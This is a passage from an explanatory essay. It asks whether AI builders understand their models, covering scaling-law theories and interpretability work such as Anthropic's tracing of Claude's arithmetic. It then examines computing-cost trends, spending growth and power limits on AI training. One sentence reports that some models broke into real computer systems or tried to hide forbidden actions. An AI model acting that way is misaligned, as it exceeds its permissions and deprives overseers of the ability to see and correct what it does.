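In that case a language model helped to explain human choices by proposing a hypothesis, and nobody had to know how the model worked. AI could contribute a great deal to the science of mind in this way. But that contribution would come from using AI to do science, whereas Sutton claims that people will understand intelligence by learning how to build it.

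## How far researchers understand the AI they have built

Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who also works on brains and neural networks, thinks the people who build language models don't understand them. If he is right, building a machine doesn't necessarily bring understanding of it. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes that AI is about to transform society and yet "we hardly understand how it works". He is still optimistic, and like Sutton he expects a single science of intelligence that covers brains and machines. He thinks physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers will build it together.

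He takes his test of understanding from Richard Feynman, and it is more demanding than Feynman's blackboard remark about creating things. Feynman suggested that we understand a physical system if we can predict something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. An engineer can tell without a computer that a river will speed up where its banks narrow and will swirl behind a bridge pier. For a language model, the equivalent of solving the equations is running the model. By this test, developers who can only find out what a model will do by running it don't understand what they have built.

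### The gap between networks and brains

Ganguli compares networks with people to measure what is missing. A large language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about 100 million, five orders of magnitude fewer. He estimates a person would need 240,000 years to read what the model reads. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can take tens of megawatts, about six orders of magnitude more.

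The first figure includes only language, and children also learn by looking at things and handling them. Ganguli doubts that this explains much of the gap, because it is hard to see how watching more objects would help anyone discover quantum mechanics. He suspects that teaching matters more. Adults choose what to tell a child and in what order, and children try things out for themselves, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word in random sentences from the internet.

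The second figure compares rates of energy use, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. A hundred-day training run at 20 megawatts uses 48,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 9,000 times as much, so the gap in total energy is closer to four orders of magnitude. Developers can also copy the finished network as often as they like.

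McCarthy thought that a program's need for enormous computation showed that its designers had not found the efficient mechanism. The data gap is good evidence of this kind of ignorance. The energy gap is weaker evidence, because some of that gap comes from the chips. Ganguli explains that digital computers use energy to make every step fast and reliable, whereas a brain's parts are slow and often fail, and only the final result has to be good enough.

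### What scaling laws predict

The simple scaling law given earlier predicts a model's loss from the computation used in training. A more detailed version separates the size of the network from the amount of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in 2022 to the results of more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N<sup>α</sup>* + *B* / *D<sup>β</sup>*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because no one can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues found *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

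Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. With ten times as much text, the last term falls to 0.086 and the loss to 1.86, which raises the probability to about 16%.

The five constants come from fitting a curve, and nothing in the formula explains their values. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had read off the original charts, they got 0.37 for *β* and 1.82 for *E*. The new value of *E*, the floor, leaves much less room for improvement, and no theory predicts what that value should be.

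The formula also doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.86 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't, so developers still find this out by testing. Nguyen adds that nobody has a reliable way to tell when an input differs so much from the training data that the network will fail on it.

Scaling laws describe what happens under a particular way of training, so they do not set a limit on how fast machines can learn. In 2022 Ganguli and his colleagues showed that error can fall faster than a power law if developers choose the training examples carefully. A better understanding of learning might change the laws.

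### Theories of why networks learn

Ganguli writes that a theory of one scaling law has emerged only recently. He developed it with Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and Matthieu Wyart in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026). They set out to predict how fast error falls with more training text, using only measurements of the text.

The argument starts from the fact that words influence later words, but less and less with distance. Suppose the correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls as *n*<sup>−*p*</sup>. A learner with *D* tokens of text can only estimate such a correlation with a random error of about 1/√*D*, so it cannot detect any correlation weaker than that. This limits how far back it can usefully look, to a distance of about

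*n* = *D*<sup>1/(2*p*)</sup>

Looking further back makes prediction easier. Suppose the avoidable error falls as *n*<sup>−*q*</sup> when the learner can use *n* tokens of context. Putting the two together gives

avoidable error ∝ *D*<sup>−*q*/(2*p*)</sup>

If *p* were 1 and *q* were 0.5, the exponent would be 0.25, and ten times as much text would cut the avoidable error by 44%. Anyone can measure *p* and *q* by counting words, before training a network. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the exponents they measured were close to the predicted ones.

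This is a good explanation of a scaling law because it traces the exponent to properties of language and shows how the law would change if people wrote differently. But it covers only the effect of more text, not of larger networks, and the tested models were tiny by current standards.

An older puzzle is why training works at all. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, and many researchers once expected it to get stuck in local minima, where the error rises in every direction. Ganguli proposes that local minima with high error are rare when a network has many parameters. If a coin toss decided whether the error rose or fell in each direction from a flat point, one flat point in four would be a local minimum with two parameters, about one in a thousand with ten, and practically none with a billion. Training could then almost always reduce the error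 further until it was close to the lowest possible. Real directions don't behave like independent coin tosses, and Ganguli claims only that this picture may be a large part of the answer.

A network that fits its training data may have memorized it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes why theorists expected memorization from any network with more parameters than examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. Networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, did well on new pictures. So a network's capacity to memorize doesn't determine whether it will, and an explanation of why networks do well on new pictures has to involve the structure of the data and the way training exploits it.

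Mason Kamb and Ganguli explained one such case in 2025. Image generators called diffusion models learn to turn random noise into pictures. A model that learned this perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures, yet real models produce new ones. Kamb and Ganguli studied networks that look at small patches and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. They showed that these limitations force a network to build each picture from patches of different training pictures. Their formula, which involves no training, accounted for about 90% of the variation in what trained networks produced on sets of small, simple images. It also helps explain why image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, since each patch can fit its neighbours even when the total number of fingers is wrong. The formula's predictions were less accurate for networks that also link distant parts of the image,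 as most modern generators do.

Both of these recent theories pass Feynman's test within a small area. No theory yet passes it for the behaviour people care about in a large language model, such as whether the model will invent a reference.

### How a network adds

Interpretability researchers take a trained network and try to work out which computations it performs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company was selling at the time.

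Researchers first trained a substitute for parts of an AI model. The substitute was made of units called features, most of which respond to something a person can name. The researchers then traced which features activated which others as the model answered a question.

When the question was 36 + 59, the researchers found that the model used two parallel paths. On one, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate works if it is off by less than five.

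No programmer designed this method, and schools don't teach it. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Asking a model how it works is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

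A traced path might be plausible but wrong, so the researchers also tested paths by changing them, which gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". In a test on rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began a line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

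But they cover very little of the model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only part of what the model was doing. Anthropic wrote that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### How much of a network researchers can read

Progress has been slow because single units in a network often seemed to make no sense. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores each concept as a combination of units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which units 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair",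 and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand units form nearly 500,000 pairs, so a network could store far more concepts than it has units.

From 2023 researchers trained extra networks to find these combinations. The results were encouraging on small models but disappointing on real ones. Different teams got different lists of concepts from the same model, and a combination that seemed to represent "God" was also active on text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no obvious connection to God.

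Nick Cammarata, who helped to establish the idea of superposition, now thinks it was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he re-examined the cat-and-car unit and concluded that it detects V-shapes. In a language model, he found a unit that responded to words beginning with "pr", some Bengali and some strings of encoded text. The strings, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words. A unit's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from China, have one main job.

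In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different standards. In a fairer comparison, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units had one main meaning. This is still a large improvement, though some of it may come from a looser definition of "one meaning". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes that criticism of the Qwen figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

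Nanda also objects that knowing what single units respond to doesn't give a complete picture, because a harmless unit could do something quite different in combination with another. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units, which form about 47 billion pairs, and its behaviour can depend on much larger groups. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each answer narrows down the others. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers understand what most single units respond to but have only begun to work out how units combine.

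Two of the leading teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year has turned to work that should help with safety within 18 months and to describing what models do at other levels of detail.

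Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with failure. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write. Some models have also broken into real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. His team's difficulties also show that a predictive theory is far off. Anthropic trains Claude to have a certain character, but Lindsey reports that such training often changes its behaviour only in narrow circumstances.

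The change of priorities counts against Sutton's view that building automatically brings understanding. Companies build new models faster than a small number of researchers can explain the old ones, and those researchers are turning from general questions to the dangers of the new models. Research on how a 2024 model adds two numbers may never catch up with the models people are using.

### Engines, aircraft and crops

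A common reply is that machines often come before the theory that explains them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks with steam engines, which worked for a long time before anyone knew why. Studying steam engines led to thermodynamics.

The dates support this. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of such engines in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than

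1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub> / *T*<sub>hot</sub>

of its heat into work, where the temperatures count from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. Engineers had greatly improved the steam engine by then, but more than a century of improvements had not told them that there was a limit, or that it depended only on two temperatures.

Aircraft developed differently. The Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901, found that a constant engineers had long used to calculate lift was about 50% too high, and flew two years later. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowsky were working out the mathematics of lift at about the same time, but designers had no practical theory of real wings until Ludwig Prandtl provided one near the end of the First World War. So the Wrights had good measurements and a formula with fitted constants,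 which is roughly what scaling laws give AI companies. The later theory also applies to gliding birds, which makes it the kind of principle Sutton hopes for, one that covers both the machine and the animal.

A complete theory of neural networks could leave brains unexplained, just as a perfect understanding of steam engines wouldn't explain how a horse pulls a cart. Energy is conserved in both the engine and the horse, but Carnot's limit doesn't apply to the horse, because muscles get work from chemical reactions without first turning the energy into heat.

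There is also more to explain in a trained network than in an engine. Carnot could ignore nearly everything about an engine, and physicists can ignore single molecules in a gas because the molecules are interchangeable. The numbers in a trained network aren't interchangeable, because they hold what it has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and geography. A short theory might explain how the network learns, which is all Sutton asks for, but it probably won't explain everything the network does.

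People who cite steam and flight are also choosing cases in which researchers did develop a theory. Farmers bred crops and animals for about ten thousand years without discovering how heredity works. Gregor Mendel found its basic rules in the 1860s by crossing pea plants and counting the offspring, which farmers didn't need to do to breed better peas. Breeding resembles AI development more than engine-building does, because breeders and AI developers can both keep whatever performs best without knowing why it does.

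AI researchers have an advantage over breeders, who couldn't see a gene. They can read every number in a network and train it again with one thing changed. Cammarata, for example, retrained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 to see whether its units stayed readable. Researchers shouldn't need ten thousand years to explain what they have built, or even the hundred that preceded Carnot. But they will have to run experiments designed to explain, as Mendel did, because a company can improve its models without such experiments.

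Some advances in AI have come from theory. Ganguli points out that diffusion models began with an idea from thermodynamics, which he and his colleagues published in 2015, years before the technique produced impressive pictures.

### A theory that people cannot follow

AI systems might do the explaining themselves. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, worries about what kind of theory would result. He compares it to a chess engine's moves, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins, even when they can't say why a move is good. Scientists could similarly end up with theories that predict experiments extremely well but that nobody understands. They couldn't argue about such a theory, extend it by analogy or tell where it would stop working.

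His own examples are more reassuring. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude had taken about thirty attempts over a few hours to solve a problem Knuth had been working on for weeks. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply, but mathematicians already knew the tools and could follow the argument, so people can sometimes understand an idea they failed to have.

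Chess gives some support to this. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. They reported in 2025 that all four then did better on new positions that called for the same ideas. AlphaZero couldn't explain its play, so the researchers had to do further work to find the ideas and check that people could learn them.

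Ganguli thinks that someone who wants a drug or a proof can do without insight if they can verify that the result works, but that insight is the reason for doing fundamental science. He expects people to keep up, because they have a strong drive to understand and will shape AI accordingly. This hope about what people will choose to do doesn't show that every true theory is simple enough for them to understand.

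Sutton's first claim is that people will understand intelligence. If only machines could use the theory, people would not have won the prize, even if the theory was correct and people had built the machines. Someone who regards AI systems as humanity's successors might be happy for the machines to win it instead. Sutton's 2022 definition of the prize includes becoming beings of greater intelligence, so people could also win it by changing until they can follow the theory.

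People needn't follow every step of a theory to understand it, though. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in mathematics, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Mathematicians still know what it establishes, what the main stages are and whom to ask about each. If AI systems produced a theory of intelligence that people could divide among themselves in this way and use to predict what a new kind of mind would do, it would be reasonable to say that they understood it.

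## Whether Moore's law continues and how much of AI's growth it supplies

Sutton's second claim requires computing to keep getting cheaper, as it had for nearly a century when Moravec made his forecast. Computing is still getting cheaper, but shrinking transistors are no longer the main reason. The fall in price explains only a small part of the growth in the computation used for modern AI.

### The end of free speed

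Until about 2005, a smaller transistor was better in almost every way. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how many times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70%. They can then lower the capacitance and the voltage to 70% as well, and switch the transistor about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × (1 / 0.7), or 49%, and so does its area. A chip of the same size therefore holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and uses no more power.

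This rule, called Dennard scaling, broke down because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply as designers adapt them to lower voltages. If the voltage stays fixed, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds down. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, about 5,000 times as fast. The fastest desktop processors today reach about 6 billion.

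Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. This helps only programs that can be split into many parts. Neural networks happen to split unusually well, because most of their work is multiplying large blocks of numbers, so AI benefited from the kind of computing that kept improving. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies have used for training, has a slower clock than the Pentium 4 but does thousands of multiplications in each cycle.

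### What chipmakers plan

Transistors are still shrinking, but far more slowly than Moore's law requires. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its N2 generation in late 2025. Its A14 generation, planned for 2028, will fit just over 20% more logic into the same area than N2. Three years at Moore's 1975 rate would have brought a 180% increase. A14 will also run up to 15% faster at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed.

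The next step, A13, is smaller still. It will take up 6% less area than A14, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* dates it to 2029. Together, the two steps make logic about 28% denser in four years, a pace at which doubling takes eleven years. For customers who want to keep their N2 designs, TSMC (2026) offers a version of N2 that is 2–3% denser.

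The names of these generations make the shrinkage look greater than it is. "A14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, but nothing important on the chip is that small. Tom's Hardware reports that the Belgian research institute imec expects the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates to be 45 nanometres in that generation and 42 in the next, around 2030. Imec's plans run to a "0.3-nanometre" generation in 2038. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) explains that the gate spacing is approaching its practical limit, so engineers will need other ways to increase density, such as stacking transistors on top of each other.

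Cheaper transistors mattered more to Moravec's argument than smaller ones, and the evidence on cost is less encouraging. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost of 100 million logic gates, small groups of transistors, had stopped falling about a decade earlier. New factories and equipment had become so expensive that they cancelled the savings from fitting more transistors onto each wafer. After another industry conference, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power use and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research.

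In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that by the mid-2010s, when their figures end, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by about 7% a year, halving every decade. The industry had kept to Moore's schedule only by hiring researchers fast enough to compensate. If density now takes eleven years to double, the effort per doubling has probably risen much further.

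### What a dollar buys

The price of AI computing has nevertheless kept falling quickly. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 20 months, close to the 18 months on Sutton's chart.

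Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a comparison over nine years gives the same average rate. Epoch AI calculates that, after adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 (2016) did, and performs about 200 times as well. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, an increase of 49% a year.

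Little of this came from cheaper transistors. The P100 has about 15 billion transistors, and the GB300 has about 208 billion on two large pieces of silicon. That is 14 times as many at 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys only about 2.5 times as many transistors. The other factor of about 15 comes from getting more computation out of each transistor, mainly through circuits specialized for neural network arithmetic. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also credits specialized design, as well as better manufacturing, for the growing speed of AI chips. Designers can still refine these circuits, but they can't repeat the large gain from introducing them.

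The comparison uses Nvidia's prices, so it understates the fall in the cost of making transistors if Nvidia's profit margin has grown. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Google's own chips gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays only what its suppliers charge, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore cause a large one-time drop in the price of AI computing without any technical progress.

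Epoch AI also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on memory, software and the connections between chips.

### How much of the growth comes from cheaper computing

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown much faster than the performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5 times a year since 2020. Dividing one rate by the other gives

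5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

so spending per training run, which includes the cost of running the chips for longer, must have grown about 3.4-fold each year. Epoch AI's separate estimate for the growth of training costs is 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing supplies log(1.49) / log(5), or about a quarter of the growth. The two rates cover different years and both are uncertain, but combining the extremes of their ranges still gives a share between 17% and 37%.

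Another Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, separates the number of chips from the length of the runs.

| What changed | Growth per year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | 33% |

The first row measures chip speed, not price-performance, since a faster chip may also cost more. But it leads to the same conclusion, that developers got most of their extra computation by using more chips and running them for longer.

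If better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, cheaper computing supplies only about 15% of the growth in effective compute. If the comparison between the P100 and the GB300 is typical, cheaper transistors supply about a quarter of that 15%, or about 4% of the total growth.

Scott Alexander concludes on Astral Codex Ten that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", because AI seems on track to reach human level before the law breaks down. He is right about Moore's law in the narrow sense, but his claim goes too far if it includes the price of computing in general. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (2025), the largest training run with a public estimate, cost about $490 million. It assumes that xAI used H100s, which give about 16 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016. At 2016 prices, the same run would have cost nearly $8 billion,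 which a company as young as xAI probably couldn't have paid.

### How long spending can keep growing

A cost that grows 3.5-fold every year soon becomes impossible to pay. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion, or about 2,450 times the cost of training Grok 4. The number of years it takes to get there is

log(2,450) / log(3.5) ≈ 6.2

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a single training run would cost 1% of world output in the autumn of 2031.

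Other measurements of cost growth give later dates. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, that the record training cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or about doubled each year.

| Growth in cost per year | Years from Grok 4 to 1% of world output | Date |
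| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times (Epoch AI) | 6.2 | 2031 |
| 2.4 times (Fattorini and colleagues) | 8.9 | 2034 |
| 2 times (Poleg) | 11.3 | 2036 |

If spending then stopped growing and only price-performance improved, training compute would grow by 49% a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. The six-year figure assumes that chips keep improving at the present rate without a growing market to pay for the research, which the findings of Bloom and his colleagues make doubtful. If performance per dollar rose only as fast as TSMC plans to increase chip density, a tenfold increase would take almost forty years.

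Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the computers that companies build to train AI. He estimates that their computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, which multiplies it by 2,000 between 2022 and 2028. If funding then levels off and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. Replying to a commenter who expected chip companies' profit margins to collapse, he calculated that removing them would shorten those 22 years by at most about three.

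Investment in computing could rise past 1% of world output. In Epoch AI's economic model it may exceed 10%, because AI that does more of people's work earns enough to pay for it. But investors would have to see those earnings or expect them soon. Nesov thought a $140 billion training computer was borderline plausible in 2028, but that a $770 billion one in 2030 was implausible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

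So far, companies have kept finding the money. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank warned that the boom couldn't last unless technology spending kept accelerating, which it thought unlikely, and the consultants Bain & Company forecast that revenue would fall $800 billion short of what was needed to pay for AI's computing (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's president testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's computing bill would pass 1% of world output in early 2029.

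These bills cover experiments and running finished models as well as training, so a company can make its largest training run grow faster than its total budget for a while. But companies' plans don't extend to a trillion-dollar run. In early 2026 OpenAI forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI didn't expect to take in more cash than it spent until 2030. A run that cost 1% of world output would cost almost three times that whole training budget.

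### Electricity, chips, time and text

Physical limits may slow training before money does. Grok 4's training used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the best AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the energy for the largest run grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). At that rate, one run would need more than 800 terawatt-hours by the autumn of 2031, about a fifth of current annual US electricity use. Developers need power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build. The price of energy is not the obstacle, since Fattorini and colleagues put it at only 2–6% of the cost of training.

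In a study of whether growth could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each constraint would allow. A network of American data centres might have between 2 and 45 gigawatts available, and manufacturers might supply one run with the equivalent of 100 million H100s. The main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins chips to their memory, and the memory itself. If the largest run grows fivefold every year from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it reaches these limits in the following order.

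| Limit | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | When growth reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US power, low estimate | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | Late 2027 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Early 2030 |
| US power, high estimate | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | Autumn 2030 |
| 1% of world output | 10<sup>31</sup> | Autumn 2031 |

A company that plans three to five years ahead and pays for its own power stations could exceed the power limits, but the chip limit looks harder to overcome. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so a run on 100 million H100s would need as much computing power as 67 such sites.

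The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, and that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Training runs can grow twice as fast as these supercomputers only while developers lengthen the runs, combine several sites or take computing power away from other uses.

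Longer runs have a limit of their own. A developer largely commits to its chips and methods on the day training starts, so a long run begins with worse ones. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of *L* years that has to finish by a fixed date then achieves effective compute proportional to

*L* × *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year and methods improving threefold, *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or 1.5, and the best length is about eight months. Developers who train for longer lose more by starting early than they gain from the extra time. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute may slow after 2027 as runs approach such a limit, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it.

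Bigger projects also take longer to build. Companies can now build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. Epoch AI finds that if each tenfold increase in a company's computing power added a year to the wait for new clusters, those that a simple extrapolation predicts for about 2030 would arrive in about 2035. On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker said that growth had probably already fallen below fivefold a year.

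The public record is consistent with that view but can't confirm it. Epoch AI was still updating its page of findings in mid-2026, and the page lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Fivefold growth should have produced a run five times as large by then, but developers now publish so little about their training that one could easily have gone unreported.

Text is also running short. Two models released in 2025 trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held perhaps 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text. Nesov calculates that a training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens if the model were a mixture-of-experts network that activates one part in 32 for each token. Developers can reuse text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Even with 100 trillion good tokens, they would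 have to use each one 14 times for this run.

Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would make up for the shortage of text, because nobody had publicly shown that it could give models new abilities much beyond competition mathematics and programming. The theorems that AI systems have since proved leave little reason for this doubt in subjects where a program can check the answers. In those subjects, developers can use computation to produce new training material. The shortage is more serious for abilities that only people can judge.

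### The trend that Moravec and Sutton projected

The price trend they relied on has held up well. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> 16-bit operations per second, close to the 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second that Moravec thought a human mind would need. That is 20 doublings in the 28 years since 1997, or one every 17 months. The comparison overstates the progress, because AI chips do little except multiply and add, whereas Moravec was thinking of computers that could run any program. Ordinary processors have improved much less. Still, someone who extended the line on his chart in 1998 would have roughly predicted the price of the kind of computing that AI turned out to need.

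The computing power used to train AI has grown much faster. AlexNet, the network that started the present boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train. Thirteen years later, Grok 4 took a billion times as much. If performance per dollar had grown by 49% a year over that period, it would have multiplied by about 180, which is a quarter of the billionfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

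Cheaper computing probably contributed less than that. AlexNet's makers trained it in under a week on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. If the cards lasted three years, the training used about $5 of their value. The cost of a record-breaking run has therefore risen roughly a hundred-million-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of ten or so of the growth in computing power. The factor is this small partly because companies now buy data-centre chips, on which Nvidia earns far more than it did on gaming cards.

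Moravec blamed shrinking budgets for AI's stall before 1990, yet his forecast and Sutton's chart both hold the budget fixed at $1,000. After 2012, budgets grew several times faster than the price of computing fell. Because they left out budget growth, neither could have predicted AI's growth over the past fourteen years.

Their trend was slow because it held the budget fixed, but it could last for decades because nobody has to spend more each year to benefit from it. Spending can more than triple every year only until the early or middle 2030s, unless AI makes the world much richer. After that, developers would again depend on the falling price of computing. At 49% a year, training compute would still grow about a thousandfold between 2032 and 2050, but chip designers would have to keep finding gains that smaller transistors no longer provide.

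## How the forecasts have fared and what they say now

The price of computing fell about as fast as Moravec and Sutton expected. They and others also used that trend to make dated forecasts, and some of those dates have arrived or are close enough to check.

### Brain-sized computers

By Moravec's measure, $1,000 now buys roughly as much computing power as a brain has, so the hardware arrived in the 2020s, as he expected. Higher estimates of the brain's computing power give later dates, even if computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year.

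| Brain estimate | Operations per second | When $1,000 buys it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2026 |
| Carlsmith | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2032 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2039 |
| Bostrom (higher estimate) | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2043 |

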